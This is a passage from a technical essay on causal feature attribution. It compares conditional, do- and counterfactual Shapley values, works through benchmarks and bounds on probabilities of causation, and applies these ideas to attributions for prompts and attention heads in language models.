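Their printed equations don't produce this result. Under them, $Y = 1$ in three quarters of cases when $X_1$ is set to 1, and in half when it is set to 0. The conditional and do-Shapley values are both $\tfrac12(\tfrac34 - \tfrac58) = \tfrac1{16}$, and the counterfactual value is 1/6, so all three methods give a positive sign. The reported scores must come from different equations. The point still holds, since the values in the altered flu population are −0.81 and 0.9.

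None of these experiments had human participants. Lee and colleagues describe their method as better aligned with human intuition, but the intuitions were their own, attributed to fictional engineers named Alice and Bob. The lack of participants hardly matters for the zero scores, which follow from the causal models and the definition of admissibility. It matters more for the claim that people would find the scores natural, especially since the studies of causal judgment described earlier found that people don't always rate rarer causes higher.

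### A signal and its messenger

A test by a different group uses a chain in which $X$ sends a signal, $M$ passes it on with some noise and $Y$ receives it with more noise:

$$X \sim N(0.5,\, 0.25), \qquad M = X + \varepsilon_M, \qquad Y = M + \varepsilon_Y .$$

The second number in the first formula is the variance, and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 0.1. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* takes each variable in turn as the target and scores the other two. It compares conditional Shapley values ("SHAP") and do-Shapley values ("Causal SHAP") with its own method, Probabilistic Causal Impact. This method averages over tests of whether changing some variables would change the outcome and whether restoring them would preserve it.

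The table shows the scores when all three variables equal 1. The last column, which isn't in the paper, comes from applying do-Shapley or counterfactual Shapley values to the target variable itself. The two methods give the same scores here.

| Score of | For target | SHAP | Causal SHAP | Probabilistic Causal Impact | Applied to the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | $Y$ | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.250 |
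| $M$ | $Y$ | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.250 |
| $X$ | $M$ | 0.306 | 0.375 | 0.253 | 0.500 |
| $Y$ | $X$ | 0.139 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $Y$ | $M$ | 0.194 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| $M$ | $X$ | 0.219 | 0.357 | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows run against the arrows, so a causal score should be zero. SHAP gets all three wrong and Causal SHAP gets two wrong. But the paper applied both methods to a predictor of the target, not to the target itself. The best predictor of $X$ from the other two variables is $0.5 + \tfrac57(M - 0.5)$. Causal SHAP's score of 0.357 for $M$ correctly describes that formula, and would be wrong only as a description of what caused $X$.

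If we use the causal model to explain $X$ itself, do-Shapley values assign zero to both of the variables that $X$ causes. Two of the failures the paper attributes to Causal SHAP therefore come from the choice of what to explain. They are still a useful warning, since software for do-Shapley values usually explains a predictor.

According to the paper, $M$ should also outrank $X$ as a cause of $Y$, because $X$ acts only through $M$. Both kinds of Shapley value give a tie, while Probabilistic Causal Impact puts $M$ ahead by 0.034, a margin the paper calls fragile. Holding the third variable fixed in some of the tests widens the margin to 0.133, although the two scores then come from different settings. The paper also says that ranking direct causes above remote ones is a convention and that the opposite ranking would be equally principled, so a tie departs from the paper's preference but isn't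 a factual error.

A more serious problem appears when all three variables equal 0.5, their average. SHAP and Causal SHAP then give every variable zero, including the real causes. So do counterfactual Shapley values, although the paper doesn't test them. The actual outcome equals the average outcome, so these methods have no difference to divide among the variables. Probabilistic Causal Impact still gives $X$ 0.154 and $M$ 0.189 as causes of $Y$, because it measures the size of each change and ignores its direction. As a result, we can't tell from its scores whether a cause raised or lowered the outcome. Lee and colleagues' extended score, which adds the variance of a variable's contributions, would also be nonzero here but keep the direction.

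Probabilistic Causal Impact passes this test but isn't causally admissible in general. It draws the background factors from the whole population, not from cases that match the facts. With a single candidate cause and nothing held fixed, it equals the probability of necessity and sufficiency, so it gives Alice's sleep an attribution of 1/4.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers built tests with known answers well before the 2025 report, but most of those answers were about models or statistics, not causes. In *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*, Afchar, Guigue and Hennequin (2021) defined a feature as relevant if the output depends on it. They calculated the correct attributions for synthetic datasets and found that some leading methods gave wrong answers even after tuning. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) altered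 datasets so they knew which features a model had to use, and found faults in three popular kinds of explanation.

We can't tell from results like these whether a score describes a cause in the world, yet people often assume it does. Sarpong and Commey found published applied papers that treat a feature's score as its importance for the underlying phenomenon, or as the change to expect from raising the feature by one unit.

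In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these readings. They generated random causal models, 500 for each of eight settings, and calculated how much the average outcome would change if an intervention moved each feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. They compared these true effects with the output of various methods that received only data. The correlation between SHAP scores and true effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. In linear models, the correlation fell from 0.51 with 5 features to 0.34 with 13.

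Each feature's simple correlation with the outcome did at least as well as SHAP in all eight settings. In most of them, someone looking for causes would have done better to use these correlations than to fit a model and compute Shapley values.

Small examples from the same paper show where SHAP goes wrong. It gave high scores to a consequence of the outcome and to a common effect of the outcome and another feature, although changing either would not affect the outcome. It gave a low score to a cause that acted entirely through another feature.

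FADO, the paper's own method, is a neural network trained on millions of artificial datasets to predict intervention effects. Its predictions had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects on test models from the same families as its training models. It did less well on altered data from a real experiment, in which a retailer emailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column that was the outcome plus noise. SHAP ranked this column first, and FADO, despite its training, also treated it as a cause, estimating its effect as 1.03 instead of 0. FADO's estimate for the email's effect was −0.01, too low.

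Flaxman and colleagues also calculated do-Shapley values using the true causal model, and FADO, without the model, still came closer to the true effects in three of five families. This is weaker evidence against do-Shapley values than it seems, because a do-Shapley value averages a feature's contributions over many coalitions. Even when calculated perfectly, it needn't match the effect of changing that feature alone.

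Do-Shapley values did much better in a benchmark for individual predictions. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, generated data from a known causal model, trained a linear predictor and calculated how changing one feature would affect its output. For each of 100 cases, they ranked the features by this effect and by their attribution scores. For features with no causes in the causal model, Heskes and colleagues' version of do-Shapley values closely matched the true ranking. Conditional Shapley values and ordinary Integrated Gradients matched it much less closely.

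Michiels and colleagues propose a method that sends the path of Integrated Gradients along the arrows of a causal diagram. It did slightly better still and ran in minutes, while the Shapley methods took hours. Both causal methods received the true causal equations, so the benchmark shows how much causal knowledge helps when it is correct. Removing or reversing arrows in the diagram made the proposed method's results worse, but adding false arrows did little harm.

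Neither benchmark tests causal admissibility in the way that matters for Alice. The true effects in *FADO* are population averages, and those in *Causal Integrated Gradients* account for some features of the case but not its outcome. A method with a perfect score on either could still give a nonzero attribution to a flu shot that made no difference to the person who had it.

### What would count as a fair test?

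The correct answers in a test shouldn't come from the method being tested or a closely related one. *Causal SHAP* (2025), whose method has the same name as the one in the signal example, uses ordinary SHAP scores on a reduced set of features as one of its ground truths. Sun and colleagues test DAG-SHAP on a benchmark they built by splitting the features in the causal diagram according to their own view of how credit should flow. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) measures, among other things, how far a method's scores are from exact Shapley values. If those are conditional values, a method is penalized for correctly giving shark attacks a zero.

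Agreement between attribution methods doesn't show that they are correct. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared several methods with direct interventions inside a language model and found that how closely the methods agreed with each other didn't track how closely they matched the measured effects.

If an attribution is meant to explain a model's output, the tester also has to know what the model does. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that building a dataset around certain features doesn't guarantee that a trained network will use them. One remedy is to remove other features the network could use. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*, so that the background doesn't indicate the right answer. It is safer to write the model by hand, or to change its inputs and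 record what happens, as *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does.

A wrong score can come from a bad definition or a bad estimate, and a test should separate the two. *CAS* (2026) does this for three binary treatments. It calculates exact causal Shapley values from all eight treatment combinations, then measures how close an estimate from a fitted model comes to them. Such a test measures the quality of the estimate and assumes the definition is correct. To compare definitions, one would give every method the true causal model, so that any remaining differences came from the formulas.

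To test explanations of individual cases, the tester also needs to record each unit's background factors and use them to work out what would have happened to that unit otherwise. Nobody can observe this for a real patient, who either had the shot or didn't, so the test has to use a simulation or a rerunnable program. It should include pairs like the two flu populations, which give the same results in surveys and trials. A method that always gives both populations the same score can't be right about individuals in both.

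Such a test could determine which scores should be zero, but not how large the others should be, because their size depends on the comparison and on how we divide joint effects. The closest we can get to testing size is to check whether people given the scores predict the result of a specified change better than people without them. Testing whether an explanation is intuitive requires a different experiment, in which people who didn't design the method judge explanations without knowing which method produced them.

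## Can scores that meet the criteria be computed from data?

It depends on what we want to explain. If we want to explain a program's output and can set its inputs separately, counterfactual Shapley values equal marginal ones. An analyst can then compute them without causal knowledge by running the program on altered inputs, with comparison values drawn from a chosen population.

Scores are harder to compute for outcomes in the world, or when features cause one another. An individual's score then depends on what would have happened to them otherwise, which nobody can observe. A clinical trial avoids this problem for averages by splitting people at random, so that each group's results estimate what would have happened, on average, to the other. But a trial of the flu shot would give the same results in the original and altered flu populations, so it couldn't be used to determine whether Alice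 would have been ill without her shot, which her score depends on.

### Two models that fit the same data

Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with the investor who bought a stock and made money. Let $X_1$ be 1 for buying and 0 for shorting, let $X_2$ be 1 if the return is positive, and let the outcome $Y$ equal $X_2$. Two models differ only in how the return comes about:

$$\text{Model 1: } X_2 = X_1 \oplus U_2 \qquad\qquad \text{Model 2: } X_2 = U_2$$

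The symbol $\oplus$ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. In both models, $X_1$ and $U_2$ are independent fair coin tosses. In Model 1, $U_2 = 1$ means the price falls, so switching $X_1$ between buying and shorting always flips the outcome. In Model 2, $X_1$ has no effect on the outcome.

Under either model, buyers and short-sellers each make money half the time, so observing many such trades would not distinguish the models. Neither would an experiment that assigned people to buy or short. Both models also fit the same causal diagram, $X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$, because an arrow allows an effect without requiring one.

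The conditional and do-Shapley values for $X_1$ are 0 in both models. If $X_1$ is the only explanatory variable, its counterfactual Shapley value is 1/2 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2. No amount of data of either kind would be enough to determine which counterfactual value is right.

Lee and colleagues' "explanatory impossibility theorem" is a general result for observational data, which come from watching without intervening. Take any binary variables, and suppose that every combination of their values sometimes occurs. The theorem states that the observational distribution alone gives no information about any variable's counterfactual Shapley value. To prove it, they construct two causal models that both produce the distribution, one with the highest possible score and one with the lowest. (The second model, as printed, lists three probabilities in the wrong order and doesn't reproduce the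 data. Reordering them repairs the proof.)

Observational data put an upper limit on the score. When a single cause and its outcome both occurred, the score is the share of cases without the cause times the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. We can compute the first factor from observational data. If 99 percent of workers are exposed to a solvent, the solvent's score for an exposed worker who is sick can't exceed 0.01. The second factor could still be anything from 0 to 1.

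With two explanatory variables, even the sign of each variable's score is uncertain. Suppose each variable is present half the time, independently of the other, and both are present along with the outcome in the case being explained. Each variable's score could then be anywhere from −1/8 to 1/2.

### What surveys and experiments can narrow down

Experiments and causal assumptions make the range smaller. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, a 2026 paper, describes how Tian and Pearl found the tightest possible limits in 2000, by searching over every mixture of individual responses that agrees with the data. Lee and colleagues use the limits for a cause and an outcome that share no hidden common cause:

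$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{P(y_{x'})}{P(y_x)}\right) \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(y'_{x'})}{P(y_x)}\right).$$

Here $PN$ is the probability of necessity, $P(y_x)$ is the share of people who would have the outcome if everyone had the cause, $P(y_{x'})$ is the share who would have it if nobody did, and $P(y'_{x'}) = 1 - P(y_{x'})$. The lower limit holds because at most a share $P(y_{x'})$ of people would have had the outcome anyway, so any excess must be due to the cause. The upper limit holds because the outcome can be due to the cause only in people who would not have had it otherwise.

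For Alice's flu shot, the limits are 0 and 1, so her score could be anything from 0 to 0.9. The two flu populations described earlier give the two ends of this range. The medical premise that the shot never causes flu narrows the range to exactly 0.

The limits are much more useful for the refused applicant at the first bank. Three quarters of people without jobs lack savings, compared with one quarter of people with jobs. If jobs and savings have no hidden common cause, the probability that her missing job was necessary for the refusal is between 2/3 and 1. Her job's score is then between −1/4 and −1/6, and her savings' score is between −1/3 and −1/4. The exact scores given earlier, −1/6 and −1/3, relied on the assumption that nobody saves only when unemployed. Without it, the data and the diagram still show that lacking a job counted against her, but not exactly how much.

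Hidden common causes make the scores even harder to compute from data. In the exam example, unrecorded study habits affect both sleep and exam scores. The table shows what an analyst could conclude about the sleep of Alice, the student, if sleep is the only explanatory variable.

| What the analyst has | Probability of necessity | Score for sleep |
|---|---|---|
| A survey | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 |
| A survey and an experiment on sleep | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 1/6 |
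| Both, and the premise that good sleep never lowers a score | 0 | 0 |
| A survey, and the false premise of no hidden common cause | 2/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 |

The second row comes from Tian and Pearl's limits for combined data. The experiment would show that half of all students would do badly if everyone slept badly. In the survey, 3/8 of students sleep badly and do badly, so the remaining 1/8 sleep well but would do badly if they slept badly. Since 3/8 of students sleep well and do well, at most a third of them can owe their result to sleep.

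In the last row, the true score of 0 lies outside the interval. The analyst has mistaken the effect of good habits for an effect of sleep, and a larger survey would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Comparing a survey with an experiment can fail to reveal a hidden common cause, as an example in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) shows. A casino has three slot machines and predicts from each customer's mood which one the customer will choose. It gives that machine a 40 percent chance of winning and gives the other two 60 and 20 percent. Customers win 40 percent of the time on each machine, whether they choose it themselves or an experimenter assigns it. Yet someone who chose machine 2 would have won 60 percent of the time on machine 0. The comparison misses mood, a hidden common cause of the choice and the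 payout, because its effects cancel out in the averages.

*Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) cites work that combined surveys, randomized trials and samples with selection bias in one model. That work found that each added kind of data usually narrowed the limits. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), without an experiment or further assumptions, a survey can never rule out that the share of people whose outcome depends on the treatment is zero.

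Assumptions about individual responses can also help. For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) finds that an exact answer is generally impossible, but even a weak assumption can considerably narrow the range of possible answers. One such assumption is that people who would do well with a treatment would also tend to do well without it.

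Stronger assumptions can give a single answer. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) studies models in which each variable depends on its own background factor in a reversible way, so we can infer the background factor from what happened. Both of the investor's models are reversible, so reversibility alone can't determine which one is right. If we also require the background factor to push the return in the same direction for buyers and short-sellers, only Model 2 remains. But Model 2 would be the wrong choice for a stock, because a falling price hurts buyers and helps short-sellers.

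### Searching for the lowest and highest score

Formulas like Tian and Pearl's cover only simple cases. For larger problems, Lee and colleagues adapt an algorithm from Xia and colleagues that uses neural causal models. These are structural causal models whose equations are neural networks. The analyst supplies the causal diagram, which determines the inputs of each network. Variables that share a hidden cause also share a source of random noise.

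Xia and colleagues prove that, for variables with finitely many values, such networks can reproduce any causal model with the same diagram, including all of its counterfactuals. A search over the networks therefore covers every possible answer.

The algorithm trains two of these models to match the same data, one with the lowest possible score and the other with the highest. If the two scores are equal, the data and the diagram determine the score. Otherwise, the true score lies between them. For the investor, the first model should end up close to Model 2, with a score of 0, and the second close to Model 1, with a score of 1/2.

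Lee and colleagues tested this on their three small artificial models, and the limits matched those they calculated by formula. For the colored digits, which required a network that generates images, the intervals contained the true scores.

The guarantee assumes that training finds the true minimum and maximum. Neural network training often fails to reach them, and the computed interval would then be too narrow and could miss the true score, with no obvious sign to the user. Running the search from many starting points and allowing for sampling error in the data would both help. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that scaling up the method is still a challenge.

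### Why averages are easier

Analysts can often compute do-Shapley values exactly from observational data if they know the causal diagram. The values require the average outcome under interventions on every coalition of variables, and 20 variables form more than a million coalitions. Jung and colleagues showed in 2022 that the data determine all of these averages if no variable is connected to one of its direct effects through hidden common causes, which is quick to check. The exam example fails this test because study habits link sleep to the exam score.

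*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, February 2026) replaced this with an exact condition. The data determine the do-Shapley values if and only if they determine the effect of each variable on its own, so an analyst with 20 variables needs to check 20 effects.

Estimating the averages is a separate task, for which Jung and colleagues proposed three estimators. One reweights the observed cases to imitate an experiment, another predicts outcomes by regression, and the third combines the two and still converges on the right answer if only one of the two, the weights or the regression, is wrong. In simulations with three features, the combined estimator's feature rankings had rank correlations of 0.8 to 1.0 with the true do-Shapley ranking, while rankings by conditional Shapley values had correlations of −0.74 to 0.52.

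The scores were difficult to compute because each coalition could need its own formula and its own fitted models. In September 2025, Parafita and colleagues showed that a single fitted causal model can be used for every coalition. They also skipped redundant calculations. For example, if a job affects the bank's decision only through savings, and an intervention already fixes the person's savings, fixing the job as well changes nothing. For one case with 100 variables in a simulated linear model, training took 16 seconds and computing the scores took about 21 minutes, compared with 26 minutes without the shortcuts. The average error was 0.00027. The shortcuts save no time when every variable affects the outcome directly.

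Witter and colleagues use the same redundancy to compute the scores exactly. In a chain of 20 variables, each affecting only the next, the million coalitions have only 21 different values, because only the coalition member closest to the outcome matters. Their algorithm finds the distinct values without going through every coalition, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of distinct values. On 156 real datasets, that number was often far below the worst case. Once the algorithm had evaluated every distinct value, only rounding error remained. Witter and colleagues learned the causal diagrams from the data and treated them as correct, so they tested the calculation but not the diagrams.

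Parafita and colleagues' approach works because any causal model that has the right diagram and fits the data gives the same do-Shapley values, provided the data determine those values. The fitted equations don't have to be the true ones. Counterfactual scores, however, can differ between models that meet these conditions. Both of the investor's models fit the data perfectly, but an analyst who fitted only one would report 1/2 or 0, depending on which one the software found.

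Probabilistic Causal Impact, the method from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, faces this problem because it needs a fitted causal model that can simulate counterfactuals. The paper acknowledges that many mechanisms can fit the same data equally well, so it takes a Bayesian average over the models that remain plausible and normally reports the mean score. With the investor's choice as the only candidate cause and nothing held fixed, the method gives 1/2 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely would report 1/4 however much data they collected, although neither model gives that score. It is better to report the full distribution of scores than the mean, because the distribution would show that the models give different scores.

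The methods therefore differ in what an analyst must supply and in what they return:

| Method | What the analyst needs besides data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | The program | A number |
| do-Shapley | A causal diagram under which the data determine each variable's effect | A number |
| Causal SHAP | No hidden common causes | A number |
| Probabilistic Causal Impact | A fitted causal model, including assumptions about individual responses | A distribution, usually reported as its mean |
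| Counterfactual Shapley | A causal diagram, and preferably experiments | Usually an interval |

*shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, computes Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values without a full causal diagram. The user supplies a rough ordering of groups of features and specifies which groups have hidden common causes.

### When the diagram is wrong

Martin and Haufe point out that a valid causal diagram is hard to obtain and often requires expert knowledge. They add that the usual assumption of unrelated background factors is typically an oversimplification.

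*Causal SHAP*, from September 2025, estimates the diagram from data using the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes the connection between any two that statistical tests find to be independent, either outright or after accounting for other variables. It then determines the direction of as many of the remaining connections as it can. Causal SHAP estimates the strength of each feature's effect by regression, multiplies a do-style Shapley value by the feature's share of the total strength, and rescales the scores so that they add up.

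The paper proves that a feature with no path to the target in the learned diagram gets a score of zero. In one simulation, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and lead people to drink coffee. The algorithm recovered the correct diagram, and coffee got a score of zero, whereas KernelSHAP gave it 1.95. On a medical dataset with 31 features, learning the diagram took 0.26 seconds and computing the scores took about six minutes.

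If the diagram is missing an arrow, such a score is exactly zero however strong the real effect is, and the output gives no sign of the error. do-Shapley values have the same weakness, since any variable without a path to the outcome in the diagram gets zero. Jung and colleagues' combined estimator doesn't help, because it protects against errors in the fitted models, not in the diagram.

Learned diagrams can be missing arrows for several reasons. A test on a small sample may fail to detect a real dependence. In the example of the two fair coins, the PC algorithm would disconnect each coin from the outcome even with unlimited data.

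Hidden causes can produce the opposite error. Suppose nobody recorded the weather, and profits depend on ice cream sales with some noise. Shark attacks and sales rise and fall together, so the algorithm would connect them. It couldn't tell which causes the other, so it would allow a diagram in which shark attacks raise sales. Causal SHAP could then give shark attacks some credit for the profits. The paper assumes there are no hidden variables and leaves handling them to future work.

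An unnecessary arrow usually does less harm than a missing one, because the analyst still estimates the effect from the data. The estimated score will be close to zero but rarely exactly zero. An exact zero nearly always comes from an assumption, such as a missing arrow or the premise that a flu shot never causes flu. An analyst who reports an exact zero should therefore say which assumption produced it.

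Recomputing the scores under several plausible diagrams would show how much they depend on the choice of diagram. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) runs a similar test on census data, altering a diagram with 12 variables and 26 arrows. It also notes that scores should not be completely insensitive to the diagram, since a real change in the causal structure ought to change them.

### Is an interval that includes zero an acceptable answer?

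Causal admissibility applies to a score computed from the true causal model, which the analyst doesn't have. The interval from 0 to 0.9 describes what the analyst can know about that score, so it is compatible with the criterion, even though a literal reading requires the number zero. Lee and colleagues argue that an interval is the correct answer for the investor, and that the exact zero from older methods is more precise than the analyst's knowledge justifies. I think they are right, because that zero would be false if Model 1 were true.

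A sound interval must include zero whenever admissibility requires a score of zero, but any very wide interval does that, so the end points matter more. If the score must be between 0 and 0.01, we can ignore the variable for most purposes. If it is between 0 and 0.9, we don't know whether the variable mattered, so we shouldn't report that it had no effect.

Comparing or adding the intervals of different scores can also mislead, because their ends may come from different models. The refused applicant's two scores always add up to −1/2, but the lower ends of their intervals come from different models and add up to −7/12. Someone who wants to know which of two variables contributed more should compute the range of the difference between their scores.

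Even a wide interval can be better than an exact number. A clinical trial would let us estimate the do-Shapley value of Alice's flu shot very precisely, at −0.81. But her counterfactual score is between 0 and 0.9 under every causal model that fits the trial, so −0.81 can't be right for her. A wide interval can also settle a practical question. If a court asked whether the refused applicant would more likely than not have been approved with a job, a probability of at least 2/3 would be enough to answer yes.

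## Do the criteria apply to attributions in language models?

Anyone who has a copy of a language model can change one thing and rerun it, whereas nobody can rerun Alice's year without her flu shot. The model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Researchers attribute the model's output to the words of the prompt or to the model's internal parts.

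*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) treats the network itself as a structural causal model, in which the prompt replaces the background factors and the program supplies the equations. This removes the identification problems that made the interval for Alice's score so wide. We know the causal diagram, there is no hidden common cause, and the prompt identifies the unit exactly. (If the model picks its words at random, we also need to save the random draws.) A counterfactual score is then a single number.

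The number of runs is still a problem, because GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets. We also still have to choose what to compare the case with.

Causal admissibility rules out little in language models, because changing almost any word or part of the network can shift the output slightly under some setting of the others. Most of the exact zeros it requires arise because the network's design prevents a token from affecting anything computed at earlier positions. Missing a cause is a bigger danger than crediting something that has no effect, so explanatory power matters more than causal admissibility.

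### Scores for the words of a prompt

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one passage at a time and measures how much less probable the output becomes. In an example from *TracLLM* (2025), two texts together imply that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither does so alone. Leave-one-out gives both texts a high score because the answer depends on both. But if the prompt contained each text twice, deleting any one copy would change nothing, so all four copies would score about zero.

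Real prompts often contain such repetition. For example, prompts built from templates tend to repeat instructions. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) duplicates instructions to reproduce this, and finds that methods that make one change at a time fail. Shapley values would split the credit between the copies. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compares Shapley values with leave-one-out for choosing which passages to keep in a prompt, and concludes that leave-one-out is reasonable when computation is limited but less accurate.

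Exact Shapley values are practical to compute when there are few enough pieces. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) computes them for five blocks of instructions by running all 32 combinations. It finds 183 cases in which a block helped more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one, so adding whichever block looks best at each step is unreliable.

Words also depend on one another. If we delete "San" from "San Francisco", the model has to process a phrase that was rare in its training data. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes this risk and adds that many programs therefore substitute a filler. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace, while *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces a token's internal representation with zeros, which may not correspond to any word. The resulting scores correctly describe how the model responds to that filler, but they may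 not show how it would have responded to a different prompt that someone might actually write.

A second kind of dependence arises when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt affects the reasoning and the reasoning affects the answer, much as a job affects savings and savings affect the first bank's decision. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies a model that also reads images, changes the image and the question while keeping the generated reasoning fixed. If that reasoning already states the answer, changing the question may have hardly any effect on the answer, even though a different question would have led to different reasoning. This method works well for finding out what the model still uses from the prompt at the last step, but it doesn't explain why the model reached its answer.

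*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead traces influence through the generated text. On two models with 8 billion parameters, this method outperformed direct scoring in all 40 tests, by 11 percent on average. Each test alters the prompt's pieces in order of their scores and tracks how the output changes, so it checks the ranking along one sequence of sets of altered pieces, but not the size of each score.

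*Layer-wise Target Propagation* tests attributions in two ways, by blanking the top-scoring words and by blanking everything else. Each test can reveal mistakes that the other misses. Suppose a prompt contains a needed sentence twice and an attribution gives only one copy a high score. Blanking everything except that copy preserves the answer, so the attribution passes the second test. It fails the first because blanking that copy also preserves the answer, since the other copy remains.

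### When another part takes over

Most language models are transformers. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and neurons process it at each position. Each head and neuron adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes the logits. To test one of them, researchers usually replace its output with another value, rerun the model and see how the logits change. This measures the natural total effect of a single variable, so it can miss a cause when the outcome is overdetermined.

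The best-documented case involves the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of the name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three. The margin (the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one) fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

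McGrath and colleagues had found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its outputs on 15 other prompts. When they did this at layer 18, layer 20 contributed more than before. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches parts off at random during training and so encourages redundancy.

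Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested the effect of removing single heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the model showed some compensation, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. Possibly 30 percent of it came from normalization rather than from backup by other components. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total of its components' outputs by the size of that total. Removing one contribution usually shrinks the total, so the remaining contributions count for more.

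*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gave an early general statement of the problem. It distinguishes cases where redundant parts act at once from preemption, where one part acts and a backup would act only if that part were removed. On this account, removing one part at a time identifies the active part and misses only the backup. That seems too optimistic, because a backup that compensated completely would hide the active part as well. The drop of 0.28 in GPT-2 small comes close to this case.

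Mueller also pointed out that nobody had yet shown parts acting at once in this way in a large language model, where parallel contributions usually add up. Later evidence suggests redundancy. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) looks for the smallest group of heads whose joint removal destroys a model's ability to copy text. The group grows from one or two heads in models that are small or early in training to three in larger models late in training. This doesn't establish whether the spare heads were already active or became active only after the others were removed.

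Compensation isn't universal either. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the connections that four models use to distinguish living from lifeless things, then searches again for a replacement. It finds almost nothing, though it can't rule out a backup spread thinly over many connections.

Explanatory power requires a nonzero score for a dormant backup head, since the head would matter if the main heads were missing. This requirement is debatable, as it was for the credit record that the bank never opened. An engineer who plans to delete heads needs to know about the backup, but someone who asks how the model produced "Mary" this time may reasonably leave it out.

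### Testing sets of parts

Gong and colleagues prove that scoring parts one at a time in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part, because the two can look identical until another part fails. Their method measures the effect of removing each head when the main heads are present and again when they are absent, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

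Outside this well-studied example, the evidence is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured compensation in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation across all twelve was only 0.12. The method also requires the analyst to know the main heads already.

A head's measured effect also depends on the direction of the test. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) paired each prompt about Mary and John with an altered one in which no name is repeated. Putting one of the main heads' output from the altered prompt into the normal run lowered the margin by 0.294, while putting its normal output into the altered run raised the margin by 2.575. If we treat the head and everything else as two players, these are the head's contributions when it joins last and first, respectively. Its Shapley value in this simplified game is their average, about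 1.43.

Removal alone understates the importance of heads that have substitutes, while insertion alone understates the importance of heads that work only together with others, such as those that detect the repeated name. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines removal and insertion to distinguish parts that are all needed, parts that can replace one another, and parts whose effects add up.

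Even a complete set of scores for individual heads wouldn't predict the effect of replacing a group of them. Replacing the 26 heads that earlier researchers identified as the circuit for this task lowered the margin by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is working but push toward the wrong name when it isn't.

This complicates the use of Shapley values for heads. A random order places a backup after all three main heads a quarter of the time, so the method would detect the backup without any prior hypothesis. But in those orders, about four fifths of all the other heads have on average been replaced before the backup, so much of its score would come from a network that hardly resembles the one we wanted to explain.

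For a small group of parts, we can test every subset. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons for each of about ten questions in three small models and tested all 4,096 subsets. The questions required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from a question about only the first step made most answers begin with the intermediate result, such as "France". Replacing 12 random neurons' values never changed which answer the model preferred.

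The full group was rarely necessary, since one to eight neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. The original answer needed both subsets to keep their values, as the forest fire needed both lightning and dryness, so testing either subset alone reveals its effect. This is closer to the opposite of overdetermination, despite the resemblance. The existence of two such subsets rules out the claim that one particular group is *the* cause of the answer.

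### What to put in a part's place

Every removal requires a replacement value, which corresponds to the baseline in a causal attribution.

| Replacement value | Comparison | Score of a part whose output never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A fixed value that may never occur | Can be large |
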